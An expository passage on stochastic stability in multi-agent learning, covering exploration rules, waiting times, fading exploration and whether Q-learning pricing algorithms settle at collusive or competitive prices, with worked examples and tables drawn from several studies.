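A state is consistent if every player's belief is close to the others' actual behaviour. With suitable settings, consistent states are approximate Nash equilibria. Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are the consistent states that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players.

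The resistances explain this result. The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore, so that value is the resistance of leaving the state. Wang and Wu assume that a player can always draw a belief that changes its behaviour enough to make everyone's beliefs wrong. The tests then reject all the beliefs, everyone draws again, and the group can reach any consistent state without further exploration. All other consistent states can therefore be reached from a given state at the same resistance. In a tree, each state except the root contributes its exit resistance, so the tree with the least total resistance is rooted at the state with the highest exit resistance. Here, unlike in the general case, the hardest state to leave is always stochastically stable.

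Suppose a game has three equilibria, with these values for its two players:

| Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 | Lowest f(V), both use V | Lowest f(V), player 1 uses V/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Y | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.67 |

If both players use f(V) = V, the rule selects X, although Y has the highest total payoff. If player 1 uses V/3, that player explores more readily at any given payoff, and the rule selects Y, which gives player 1 more than twice what X does. A player can therefore gain by being harder to satisfy. If player 2 also switches to V/3, the rule selects X again.

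In the two-player coordination game, this rule selects mutual A when both players use the same f, because each receives a payoff of 4, more than in any other equilibrium. Log-linear learning, which applies Boltzmann exploration to actual payoffs, selects mutual B in the same game. Both outcomes are equilibria, so neither rule is better at finding one. Log-linear learning selects B because its players respond to losses and rarely leave B, where deviating lowers a player's payoff by 2. Players using the first rule respond to success, so they rarely leave A, where each receives 4.

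### Collusion at every stable outcome

Wang and Wu apply their result to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms with no costs choose whole-number quantities, and the price is 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, they would maximize their joint profit and earn 18 each. But a firm whose rival produces 3 can earn 20 by producing 4 or 5.

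Firms that remember past output can sustain the higher profits. For example, both can produce 3 until they observe a deviation, then produce 4 for two periods before returning to 3. A firm that deviates gains 2 once and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so deviating is unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.62. Producing 4 for ever, the competitive outcome, is also an equilibrium, but the selection rule favours the collusive equilibrium because its minimum value is higher. A third equilibrium could be selected instead only if its minimum value is at least as high as the collusive one's.

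This is the main idea behind Wang and Wu's theorem that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, meaning that even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest profit in the one-round equilibrium. The theorem requires that

- some combination of quantities gives every firm more than the one-round equilibrium does;
- the firms remember enough periods and care enough about future profits;
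- they observe one another's output with little noise;
- all use the same function f, with suitably chosen learning parameters.

If the firms have identical costs and the one-round equilibrium is symmetric, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit available when all produce the same amount, even though maximising joint profit is not part of the rule.

Longer memory cannot reduce the minimum value that the rule selects if the learning parameters stay the same. A firm that remembers three periods can always behave as if it remembered two, so every consistent state with the shorter memory has a counterpart with the longer one. The rule therefore picks the highest minimum from a larger set. This guarantee applies to the profits that firms expect under their beliefs. Actual profits can fall slightly, by an amount that depends on how large an error in beliefs the tests tolerate.

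Wang and Wu's claim that collusion is inevitable under these conditions is about the limit as ξ goes to zero. At a discount factor of 0.9, the profits of 18 and 16 in the example are worth 180 and 160 in total. With f(V) = V/100, a firm explores with probability ξ^1.8 in the collusive equilibrium and ξ^1.6 in the competitive one. At ξ = 0.01, the second probability is only about 2.5 times the first, and the ratio reaches 100 only when ξ falls to 10⁻¹⁰. At ξ = 0.01, the number of equilibria of each kind and the chance of landing in them could easily matter more than this difference in exploration. A steeper f would widen the difference but also make exploration rarer.

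The rule is also hard to run. The firms need a model of the market to compute their best responses, and they must start their epochs together and sometimes restart the game. The memory required grows quickly with the number of periods remembered. If each of the two firms can produce any whole number from 0 to 12, there are 169 combinations per period, 28,561 histories of two periods and about 4.8 million of three. Wang and Wu leave decentralised and scalable versions to future work. Their theorem therefore shows that a learning rule can select collusion, but it provides little evidence about whether the pricing programs firms use today do so.

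### Prediction and design

Which states are stochastically stable depends on both the game and the exploration rule. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above are therefore not enough to determine whether two learners will mostly cooperate or defect as exploration vanishes. Knowing the general type of rule may be enough, since any rule whose exploration probabilities stay within fixed multiples of ε selects the same states as uniform exploration. But an observer who does not know whether exploration depends on estimated losses or on success has no basis for predicting which outcome will occur.

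It also matters which source of randomness vanishes. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) keeps the exploration rate fixed and makes another source of noise weak. For a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself, it derives a payoff condition that determines whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection is selected when both are stable. Too much exploration can make one of them unstable, just as mutual A becomes unstable in the coordination game when ε exceeds two-thirds.

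A designer who controls the algorithms can use this dependence by calculating which state each exploration rule would select and choosing the rule accordingly. In the example, replacing ε-greedy exploration with Boltzmann exploration in both learners makes cooperation stable, even with the same payoffs and the same rule for updating estimates. A designer who wants competitive prices has a reason to avoid that change.

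Such a design is harder to maintain if each owner can alter its own learner. Compte studies this problem with Q-learners that add a fixed bonus to the estimate for cooperating before choosing an action. A learner with a very large bonus always cooperates, and an ordinary Q-learner eventually learns to exploit it by defecting. Compte therefore lets each player choose the bonus that earns it the most, given the other's choice. The resulting equilibria can still be much more cooperative than ordinary Q-learning, because a moderate bonus makes long phases of defection rarer and shorter. Compte warns that regulators may find such biases hard to detect from outside.

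## Waiting times, and exploration that fades during a run

A lower exploration rate brings the stationary distribution closer to its limit, but the agents then take longer to reach that distribution. The ten-player coordination game, in which all-B is the stochastically stable state, illustrates both effects. The group leaves all-A when at least four players flip in the same period, and leaves all-B when at least seven do.

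| ε | Share of periods in which A is the better reply | Average wait to leave all-A | Average wait to leave all-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 3 periods | 94 periods |
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 80 | 110,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00006% | 500,000 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 0.00000006% | 5 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

When ε is small, cutting it tenfold divides A's share by about a thousand and multiplies the wait to leave all-A by about ten thousand. If the players chose once an hour, a group that started in all-A would leave it after about three days at ε = 0.1, 57 years at 0.01 and half a million years at 0.001.

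The easier exit, here the one from all-A, determines the mixing time. At ε = 0.1, a group that starts at all-A is close to its stationary distribution after a few hundred periods, although it would need about 110,000 more to leave all-B.

The wait also grows with the number of players, because more of them must flip together. At ε = 0.1, leaving all-A takes about 80 periods with 10 players, 420 with 20, 260,000 with 50 and 14 billion with 100. Ellison (1993) drew attention to this problem in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, soon after stochastic stability entered economics. Ellison found that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people play over any realistic period.

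### Playing with neighbours

The wait can be short if players interact with only a few others. Suppose the players sit on a ring and each plays the coordination game with the two players beside it. Players revise their actions one at a time, usually picking the better reply to their neighbours but making a mistake with probability ε. A is the better reply only if more than two-thirds of a player's opponents choose it, so one neighbour playing B is enough to make B the better reply.

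If one player in an all-A ring switches to B by mistake, and either neighbour revises before that player does, the neighbour switches too. The two then keep playing B because each has a B-neighbour. The players on either side of the pair switch when they next revise, and B keeps spreading around the ring without further mistakes. Leaving all-A therefore takes one mistake in a ring of any size, but getting from all-B to all-A takes mistakes by half the players.

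Such pairs form all around the ring at the same time. If a round is the time in which each player revises once on average, pairs start at a rate of about 2ε/3 per player per round, and each end advances about one place per round, so after t rounds an average of about 2εt²/3 pairs have reached any given player. Half the ring plays B when this average reaches about 0.69. By this rough calculation, that takes about ten rounds at ε = 0.01, whether the ring has a hundred players or a million.

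Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, describe Ellison's proof that the wait stays bounded as the population grows. Ellison took one small neighbourhood and supposed that nobody outside it ever plays the risk-dominant action. Even then, the whole neighbourhood very probably plays that action after some fixed time. Joining the neighbourhoods can only speed this up.

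They also examine a ring with some long-distance contact, where each player responds to its two neighbours and to two people drawn at random from the whole population. B is the better reply only if at least two of these four play it. Without noise, a small cluster of B-players tends to shrink from its edges, so the argument about pairs fails. But if ε is above 0.065, the population quickly reaches a state where more than a fraction 1 − 1.5ε plays B, and it stays near such states for a long time. At ε = 0.1, this means more than 85 per cent play B.

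### Many small steps

Waits also depend on whether agents can complete a transition in stages. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability …*, introduced two measures that can be used to test for stability and estimate the wait. A recurrent class's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the process returns to the class without exploration. The radius of the class is the lowest resistance of any path out of this basin. The coradius is the lowest resistance of any path to the class, measured from the state where this minimum is largest. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the class contains all the stochastically stable states, and the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than ε^(−coradius).

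In the ten-player game, all-B has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4, so it passes the test. The wait to reach it is of order ε⁻⁴, which is 100 million at ε = 0.01. The actual average wait is about 500,000, because any of 210 groups of four players can cause the exit.

The radius-coradius test needs a refinement to handle the three-state chain from the second section. The stable state Z has a radius of 3. The easiest path from X to Z runs through Y and has resistances of 2 and 1, so the coradius is also 3 and the test fails. But the process can stay at Y until the second move happens. Ellison's modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate state where the process can rest. Y has a radius of 1, so the coradius of Z falls from 3 to 2 and Z passes the test. The wait is of order ε⁻². At ε = 0.01, the process takes about 20,000 periods to get from X to Z. It would take about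 a million if all three exploratory moves had to happen in the same period.

Q-learners with a low learning rate often move in such stages. In the previous section, a cooperating learner with α = 0.1 needed seven trials before it preferred to defect, and its estimate did not fade between trials. Under ε-greedy exploration with two actions, a trial occurs about once every 2/ε periods, so seven trials take about 1,400 periods at ε = 0.01. Waiting for seven explorations in the same period would take longer than any experiment could run. The total resistance of a path is therefore a poor predictor of the waiting time when the process can stay in intermediate states between explorations.

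### Two rules, one distribution, different waits

Log-linear learning and Metropolis learning have the same stationary distribution at every temperature, so comparing them can show what that distribution leaves out. Jaleel and Shamma simulated both in a game played by 15 sensors scattered over a square. Each sensor chose whether to be on or off, and its payoff was the number of grid points that it alone covered, minus a running cost. The highest possible total payoff was 247.

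In 20 short runs at a temperature of 0.001, log-linear learners took 43 steps on average to reach a Nash equilibrium for the first time, and Metropolis learners took 64. But the Metropolis learners reached the best configuration in three of the runs, and the log-linear learners in only one. Longer runs gave these results:

| Temperature | Steps | Log-linear learning | Metropolis learning |
|---|---|---|---|
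| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | Stayed at one equilibrium, not the best | Switched equilibrium once, but never reached the best |
| 0.004 | 1,000,000 | Reached the best configuration slowly | Reached it sooner |
| 0.0096 | 50,000 | Reached it quickly and returned at once after leaving | Reached it quickly but repeatedly left for long periods |

At the lowest temperature the stationary distribution is most concentrated on the best configurations, yet neither rule reached any of them within a million steps. Jaleel and Shamma use this one simulated system to motivate an analysis of how long each rule stays in a group of states, not to draw general conclusions.

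Metropolis and log-linear learning treat small improvements differently. Suppose a player's current action has a payoff of 0 and two others have payoffs of 1 and 5. Under Metropolis learning, moving to the action with payoff 1 has no resistance, because it improves on the current action. Under log-linear learning, the same move has resistance 4, because the player compares it with the best available action. Metropolis learners can therefore follow some paths that log-linear learners rarely take. But a Metropolis learner considers only one randomly drawn alternative at a time, so it may take longer to find a good move when it has many actions.

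Jaleel and Shamma divide the states into groups called cycles. When the noise level T is low, the process visits every state in a cycle many times before leaving. The time it takes to leave is of order e^(H/T), where H is the cycle's exit height, the resistance the process must overcome to leave. In one of their examples, a cycle of three states has an exit height of 6 under log-linear learning and 5 under Metropolis learning, so the wait under log-linear learning is about 7 times as long at T = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as long at T = 0.1. They prove that if a group is a cycle under both rules, its exit height is never larger under Metropolis learning than under log-linear learning.

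### Small noise that does not vanish

All these waits become long as the noise vanishes. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, reply that agents may not need such low noise to reach the predicted equilibrium. They model a large population with an old convention, which pays 1 to two people who both follow it, and a new one, which pays 1 + g. A mismatch pays nothing. Everyone begins with the old convention. One randomly chosen person revises at a time, sees the share x of the population that has adopted the new convention, and uses Boltzmann exploration. That person chooses the new convention with probability

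f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − (2 + g)x)/τ)),

where τ is the temperature. The initial error rate is f(0), the probability of choosing the new convention when nobody else has.

The new convention is stochastically stable for any positive g. How soon the population reaches it depends on the difference between f(x) and x. If f(x) is greater than x, revisions raise the share of adopters on average. When noise is low, f(x) equals x at some small share of adopters, and a large population stays near that share for a time that grows exponentially with its size. With enough noise, f(x) is greater than x for every x up to one half, so the expected wait stays bounded however large the population is.

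The boundary between these two cases is sharp. One can find it by solving for the gain at which the curve f(x) just touches the line x below one half:

| Initial error rate | Gain g needed for a fast transition |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 610% |
| 2% | about 290% |
| 5% | about 74% |
| 10% | about 5% |
| 12% or more | any positive gain |

The coordination game of the earlier sections fits this model, with B as the new convention. Only what a player loses by deviating alone matters, which is 2 at mutual B and 1 at mutual A, so B has an effective gain of 100 per cent. Selection is fast if players at all-A make mistakes more than about 4.3 per cent of the time. If that rate is 5 per cent, a very large population that starts at all-A has a majority playing B after about 13 revisions per player, and 90 per cent after about 15.

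Kreindler and Young put the wait at 20 to 50 revisions per player for an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, similar to the waits that Ellison found on rings and grids. The calendar time depends on how often agents revise. It could be a day or two for programs that change prices every hour, and decades for people who reconsider a habit once a year. The wait is also longer near the boundary, because the share of adopters rises very slowly at intermediate levels there. Just above the boundary, cutting the excess gain to a quarter of its value doubles the wait.

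A large population can move quickly under Boltzmann exploration because choosing B by mistake loses less payoff as B spreads, so players do it more often. At an initial error rate of 5 per cent, a player chooses B 32 per cent of the time once a quarter of the others have adopted it. Under uniform exploration, the probability of choosing B stays at ε until a third of the population plays it, and 100 players with a mistake rate of 10 per cent need 14 billion periods to move. Kreindler and Young obtain similar results with uniform mistakes only if players respond to a small random sample of others, because chance variation between samples also makes the average response change gradually.

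Sampling can remove the need for high noise. If each person looks at s others and g is greater than s − 2, one adopter in the sample is enough to make the new convention the better reply. At any noise level, the wait then stays bounded as the population grows. With samples of two, any positive gain is enough. Less noise still means a longer wait, because somebody has to adopt the new convention first.

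*Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) extends the argument to people who respond only to their neighbours in a network. On a random network with little clustering, the wait usually grows exponentially with the network's size unless the gain is very large. But if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the gain is at least 150 per cent, the new convention spreads widely in fewer than 80 revisions per person, on average, in any network without isolated members. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, an 83 per cent gain is enough to keep the wait bounded, though not necessarily below 80 revisions per person.

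These results support stochastic stability's choice of equilibrium more than its method of taking noise to zero. The fast transitions occur because noise has made the old convention unstable, which never happens in the limit of zero noise. They also require either substantial noise or a large gain. When two conventions are almost equally good and the error rate is 1 or 2 per cent, the convention that a large, well-mixed population follows still depends on its history.

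### When exploration fades

Many learning programs explore less as they gain experience. People often hope that these programs will explore enough at first to find the stochastically stable state and then settle there. Whether they do depends on how fast exploration fades.

Suppose an exit requires n agents to explore in the same period, and the exploration rate in period t is t^(−k). The probability that all n explore together is then t^(−nk), and the sum of these probabilities over all future periods is the expected number of such coincidences. If nk is at most 1, the sum is infinite, and because agents explore independently in each period, the coincidences recur for ever. If nk is greater than 1, the sum is finite and the coincidences eventually stop.

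Leaving all-A in the ten-player game takes four simultaneous flips and leaving all-B takes seven, which gives three cases if each player flips with probability t^(−k):

- If k is at most 1/7, the group keeps leaving both states for ever, but its chance of being in all-A goes to zero.
- If k is above 1/7 and at most 1/4, the group eventually leaves all-A for the last time and stays in all-B.
- If k is above 1/4, the group can lock in at either state.

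The schedules that guarantee all-B are slow. With k = 1/4, the exploration rate takes 10,000 periods to fall to 0.1 and 100 million to fall to 0.01. With k = 1/2, it reaches 0.01 after only 10,000 periods, but a group in all-A at that point has a 2 per cent chance of ever leaving.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of the guarantee for their learning rule, in which players repeat the more successful of their last two actions. Players may explore at different rates, and the process converges to the stochastically stable states if the product of everyone's rates sums to infinity over time. If N players share the same schedule, each can explore at rate t^(−1/N), which falls slowly enough even if leaving a state requires all of them to explore at once. With ten players, this rate takes ten billion periods to fall to 0.1.

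The bound on convergence time is also discouraging for large groups. With N players, the bound on the number of periods needed to get within a distance d of the limit distribution is of order 1/d^(N+1). Halving d therefore multiplies the bound by 8 for two players and by about 2,000 for ten.

The number n counts only the explorations that must happen at the same time. If learners can leave a state through seven separate trials, coming to rest after each one, n is 1 and the exits can continue for any k up to 1.

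Exponential decay is too fast for any of these exits to recur indefinitely. If the exploration rate is e^(−βt), the expected number of periods in which n agents explore together is about 1/(nβ). This is finite even for n = 1, so the learners eventually make their last exploratory move and lock in.

### Cooling schedules and freezing

Simulated annealing has the same problem. In this optimisation method, a program searches for the best solution by making random changes. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that worsens the solution by H with probability e^(−H/T). The temperature T falls during the search, so the program can escape from poor solutions early and settle later. Metropolis learning uses the same acceptance rule at a constant temperature.

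Suppose that the temperature falls as T = c/ln t for a constant c. The probability of accepting a loss of H is then t^(−H/c). By the sum used above, the program can keep escaping from a solution only if the loss H needed to leave it is at most c. The ratio H/c plays the same role as nk. With c = 2, the temperature reaches 0.1 only after about 500 million steps. If T instead falls by a fixed percentage per step, escapes eventually stop for every H above zero, as they do under exponentially fading exploration.

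A process whose exploration fades can still end in the right state if the fading is slow enough, and comparing two rates gives a simple estimate of the result. The gap between the process and its stationary distribution shrinks by a fraction of about a + b per period, where a and b are the two exit probabilities. Under exponential decay, the exploration rate shrinks by a fraction β per period. While a + b is much larger than β, the process stays close to the changing stationary distribution. When a + b falls to about β, the process begins to lag, and its state soon stops changing.

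In the pricing chain of the first section, with β = 0.00001, the two speeds are equal at ε = 0.0009, where High's stationary share is 8.4 per cent. With β = 0.001, they are equal at ε = 0.027, where the share is 73 per cent. These shares are close to the proportions of runs that end in High, which are 8 and 69 per cent respectively. The final state of a fading run therefore resembles a draw from the stationary distribution at a positive exploration rate, and the speed of fading determines that rate.

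### What holds prices up in the pricing experiments

The pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues set the exploration rate in period t to e^(−βt). If β = 0.00001, for example, each program draws a random price about 100,000 times in total, however long the run. Half of these draws come in the first 69,000 periods. After 691,000 periods the rate is 0.001, and each program will make only about 100 more random draws. The chance that both programs will ever again draw a random price in the same period is then about 5 per cent. An exit that needs both programs to explore at once is therefore very unlikely from then on, although each still occasionally explores alone.

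Meylahn and Schäfer point out that research on algorithmic collusion usually measures the probability that programs end at high prices once learning has effectively stopped. In the two-state chain, faster fading raised this probability without any change in the market. The chain is only an illustration, and with other exit probabilities faster fading could make low final prices more likely instead. But it shows that a high price at the end of a run may reflect the exploration schedule as well as the incentives to keep prices high.

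Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) make this criticism of the experiments themselves. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, they identify fading exploration as a key driver of cooperative behaviour among pricing algorithms. They also argue that the apparent rewards and punishments between programs may be artefacts of the learning process.

Punishment matters because high prices alone are not evidence of a collusive strategy. Two programs might keep their prices high only because neither has tried undercutting often enough to learn that it is profitable. In that case, if one undercuts, its rival carries on as before and the undercutter earns more. Calvano and colleagues emphasise a pattern of high prices combined with punishment for undercutting. If a program loses more from the punishment than it gains by undercutting, the high prices are not simply the result of a failure to discover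 a profitable price cut.

A reaction from the rival is not enough to establish this, because the punishment must also outweigh the gain from deviating. In the previous section's Cournot example, one period of punishment would not have done so, and two periods did only for patient firms. The relevant evidence is therefore the deviator's total discounted profit, including what it earns after the rival reacts.

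Punishment that passes this test is good evidence against the claim that the programs merely stopped exploring before they discovered undercutting, but not against the claim that fading exploration produced the punishment. A program's response to a deviation depends on its estimates for combinations of past prices that rarely occur once exploration fades. With β = 0.00001, each program formed many of these estimates while its rival was still pricing largely at random, and outdated estimates can survive because the programs seldom revisit those combinations. A punishment that deters undercutting may therefore still be left over from early learning.

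These two claims need different tests. Forcing one program to deviate after exploration has ended shows whether the final strategies deter undercutting. Keeping exploration constant shows whether the strategies survive continued testing, because each exploratory price cut can set off a punishment and the programs learn from the resulting profits. If the punishments are outdated, this learning should eventually remove them.

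Meylahn and Schäfer take the second approach in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and find that Q-learners can still use cooperative strategies most of the time. Q-learners can therefore sustain cooperation in that game without fading exploration. This weakens the criticism as a general claim about learning algorithms, but a result from a two-action game cannot establish how much fading exploration contributed to the high prices in an experiment with fifteen actions.

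## Pricing algorithms without memory: a long run that simulations do not reach

Programs that do not remember past prices cannot punish a rival for undercutting, but they can still end up charging high prices. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found collusion among simulated firms that could not punish or communicate with one another.

This was puzzling because a simple argument implies that Q-learners should end at a Nash equilibrium. Once both learners have settled, each faces an unchanging environment, where Q-learning finds the best action. Each should therefore be playing a best reply to the other, which means mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma without memory.

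*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2006, later a 2007 conference paper), by Waltman and Kaymak, examines this argument for learners with a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0, like those in the section on exploration rules. Two such learners form a Markov chain with 16 states. Waltman and Kaymak prove that uniform exploration always selects defection, while Boltzmann exploration selects cooperation for some payoffs. The argument fails in those cases because a learner's estimate for an action it almost never takes can be out of date.

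They also simulated learners whose exploration faded over 500,000 periods. In one version of the game, each player received 9 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector received 10 and its partner 0. The table shows the results for ε-greedy learners. The last column gives how many trials a learner with a cooperating partner needs to raise its estimate for defecting from 1 to above 9.

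| Learning rate | Runs ending in mutual cooperation, out of 50 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 43 |

Waltman and Kaymak describe their theory as quite robust, and the ε-greedy learners did nearly always defect when the payoffs for cooperation were lower. But in this game, lowering the learning rate reversed the outcome, even though the vanishing-exploration limit is mutual defection at every learning rate. Xu and Zhao find the same disagreement between the limit and simulations in pricing games and try to explain it.

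### Any shared price can persist without exploration

Their theorem covers two-player games in which each player picks one of a finite number of actions, ranked here from the lowest price to the highest. The payoffs must meet four conditions:

- when both players choose the same price, a higher price pays both of them more, and even the lowest price pays more than losing does;
- the player with the higher price loses, and a loser's payoff is the same at all prices;
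- at any shared price above the lowest, at least one lower price would earn more;
- a player never earns less because its rival raises its price.

These conditions fit Bertrand competition, in which two firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one. They also fit the prisoner's dilemma and some auctions. In all these games, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the lowest price. The conditions exclude the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, where the products differ and the firm with the higher price still sells something. Xu and Zhao extend the analysis to such markets in a companion paper.

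Suppose two firms with no costs can charge 4, 6, 8 or 10 for an item that one customer buys in each period. If both charge the same price, each earns half that price on average. If one undercuts the other, it earns its full price and the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, a payoff repeated every period is worth twice its amount, so sharing the market forever is worth 10 to each firm at a price of 10, and 4 at a price of 4.

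The learners' estimates lie on a finite grid, so the process is a finite Markov chain. Xu and Zhao prove that without exploration, every recurrent class is an absorbing state in which both learners charge the same price. This can be any available price, as long as each learner's estimate for it is accurate and higher than its estimates for the other prices.

Different prices cannot persist, because the learner with the higher price earns nothing and its estimate for that price falls towards zero. The lowest price always wins at least half the customers, so the losing learner's estimate for it is eventually higher. The learners also cannot alternate for ever between two shared prices, because they would have to charge different prices while switching. If exploration stops, a pair can therefore remain at 10 permanently, although each firm would earn more by charging 8.

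### Two moves to leave, one move to get closer

In what Xu and Zhao call the Nash state, both learners estimate the highest value for the lowest price and have accurate estimates for all the others. In the example, each learner's estimate is 4 for charging 4, and 2 for charging 6, 8 or 10, because a firm that tries one of these higher prices earns nothing in that period and then returns to a future worth 4, which is discounted by half.

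One exploratory move cannot dislodge this pair. A learner that tries 10 alone gets 0 + 2, which matches its estimate. Its rival sells to every customer for one period, which raises the rival's estimate for the price 4, but that estimate then falls back to 4. If both try 10 in the same period, however, each gets 5 + 2 = 7, and with a learning rate above 0.4, both then prefer 10.

A chain of absorbing states leads from any other absorbing state to the Nash state, with one exploratory move at each step. The Nash state is therefore the only stochastically stable state, by the tree argument from the section on exploration rules. Most of the proof shows that this chain always exists.

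Undercutting might provide the chain. If both learners charge 10 and one tries 8, it gets 8 + 5 = 13, so after enough trials it switches to 8. The other learner then sells nothing, and its estimate for 10 falls until it switches to another price, perhaps 6. The first learner then loses its customers and switches in turn. If each switch is to a lower price, both end up charging 4.

This process can break down because the estimates for low prices may be too high. Suppose both learners charge 10 and one tries 4. It earns 4 and adds half of its best estimate, for a total of 9. But charging 4 forever is worth only 8 if the rival never matches it, and 4 if the rival does. The total of 9 is too high because it combines one period at the low price with a future at the high one. Learners that start with optimistic estimates have the same problem.

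Such an estimate can send prices back up. Suppose learner 1 has a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates of 10 for the price 10 and 9 for the price 4, and learner 2 starts charging 8. Learner 1 sells nothing, and after three periods its estimate for 10 has fallen to about 8.57, so it switches to 4. It now wins every customer, but its estimate for 4 falls toward 8, the total a firm gets if it always wins at that price. After 11 periods at 4, the estimate drops just below the one for 10, and learner 1 goes back to charging 10. If learner 2, which has been losing customers, has also returned to 10, the pair can settle there again.

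Prices are back where they started, but learner 1's estimate for a price of 4 has fallen from 9 to about 8.57. In general, while a learner keeps choosing one price, its estimates for the others do not change, so it can abandon that price only after the estimate for it has fallen. Each time prices rebound, some low price has become less attractive, so the estimates do not all return to their earlier values when prices do.

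Xu and Zhao use this fact to rank absorbing states by how close they are to the Nash state. They first compare learner 1's estimates for the low prices, starting with the lowest, and count the state with the lower estimate as closer. If these estimates are equal, the state with the lower shared price is closer. If the shared prices are equal too, the state in which learner 2 has a higher estimate for a particular profitable undercut is closer.

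In the proof, only learner 2 explores, by trying that undercut. The new state counts as closer if the pair settles at a lower price, or if learner 1 temporarily drops to a lower price and then abandons it. It also counts as closer if they return to the same price without learner 1 having gone lower, because learner 2's estimate for the undercut has risen. Each step moves the pair strictly closer, and the grid is finite, so the chain must eventually reach a state where both charge the lowest price. Further single trials then correct the remaining estimates.

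### Why the learners take so long

The chain in the proof shows only that a route exists. In a simulation, learner 1 explores too, and whenever it tries 4 while the pair is charging 10, its estimate for 4 moves back towards 9, undoing some of the progress. Exploration can therefore start the undercutting that lowers prices, but it can also restore the inflated estimates that raise them again.

Xu and Zhao measured how long the learners take with 100 prices between 0.1 and 1, for a good worth 1 to customers. They held the exploration rate at 10⁻¹⁰ and ran 100 sessions for each setting. They set every initial estimate to the highest possible discounted payoff, which makes the Nash price harder to reach. A session ended when the learners' estimates for every price above the lowest had fallen below the value of sharing the market at the lowest price. After that, no single exploratory move could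 raise prices again.

Simulating every period would be impossible at this rate, so the program draws the times of the exploratory moves at random. It follows the learners step by step after each move until their choices settle, then uses a formula to jump to the next move. A unit of time is 1/ε periods, in which each learner explores once on average. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ one unit is ten billion periods, but the simulation needs nearly the same number of units as at ε = 10⁻⁵.

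The usual theory of waiting times cannot explain how this number varies. Each step towards the Nash state takes one exploratory move, and the learners can settle between steps, so Ellison's modified coradius is 1 and the wait is of order 1/ε at every learning rate and discount factor. This calculation omits the constant that multiplies 1/ε, which is the number of units. When both learners explored every price, the average number ranged from about 260 to 6 billion across the settings that finished.

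To explain this range, Xu and Zhao approximate the learners' progress by a random walk from position 0 to position L, the Nash state. At each exploration, the walk moves one step forward with probability p and one step back with probability q. Otherwise it stays put, and it cannot go below 0. Let d(x) be the expected number of explorations needed to advance from position x to x + 1. Then d(0) = 1/p, and for higher positions

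d(x) = 1/p + (q/p) · d(x − 1),

because the walk must make up for any steps back. Adding these times gives the expected number of explorations from position 0 to L:

H = L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] · [(q/p)^L − 1].

If p and q are equal, H is L(L + 1)/(2p) instead.

With L = 20, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the walk takes 180 explorations on average to converge. Swapping the two probabilities raises this to about 99,500. Doubling the length to 40 raises the first average to 380 and the second to about 330 million. Convergence time therefore grows linearly with the length when the walk tends to move forward, and exponentially when it tends to move back.

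### The discount factor and the learning rate

To connect the walk to the learners' settings, Xu and Zhao rewrite the Q-learning rule as

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(1 − δ) · [π/(1 − δ) − Q(a)] + αδ · [max Q − Q(a)].

The last term is zero when a learner plays its preferred price. When the learner explores, the term moves its estimate for the explored price towards its highest estimate, which is how the estimates for low prices become inflated. The product αδ therefore controls how strongly exploration inflates estimates, while α(1 − δ) controls how quickly ordinary play corrects them.

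The random-walk model, fitted to more than 8,000 combinations of these two rates and different exploration rules, explains over 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of convergence time. A close fit is not surprising for a model with many free parameters, but a simpler version also predicted the results of new simulations outside the fitted range. The length L grows as α(1 − δ) falls. When both learners explore all prices, p and q both rise with αδ, but q rises faster.

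A higher discount factor thus makes the walk longer and also makes steps back more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fitted equations give roughly these values:

| Discount factor | Length | Forward probability | Backward probability | Expected time, in units of 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 2,700 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 580,000 |
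| 0.9 | 155 | 0.068 | 0.086 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row is only a rough extrapolation, because it lies beyond the settings for which the simulations finished. Even the second row's wait of 2,700 units is about 300 years if the learners explore at a rate of 0.001 and change prices once an hour.

The learning rate has a less regular effect. Lowering it lengthens the walk but also weakens the inflation, which makes forward steps more likely relative to backward ones. At a discount factor of 0.75, the same equations give 580,000 units for a learning rate of 0.1, 12 million for 0.05, 210,000 for 0.02 and 330,000 for 0.01. The sharp fall occurs where forward steps become more likely than backward ones. At discount factors of 0.25 and 0.5, Xu and Zhao find that a lower learning rate always lengthens the wait.

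### Restricting what the learners explore

If inflated estimates cause the delay, learners that do not try unprofitable low prices should reach the Nash price sooner. Xu and Zhao tested this by restricting which prices one or both learners could explore. The table gives the median and longest convergence times across settings, in units of 1/ε. A profitable price is one that would earn the learner more in the current period than its present price.

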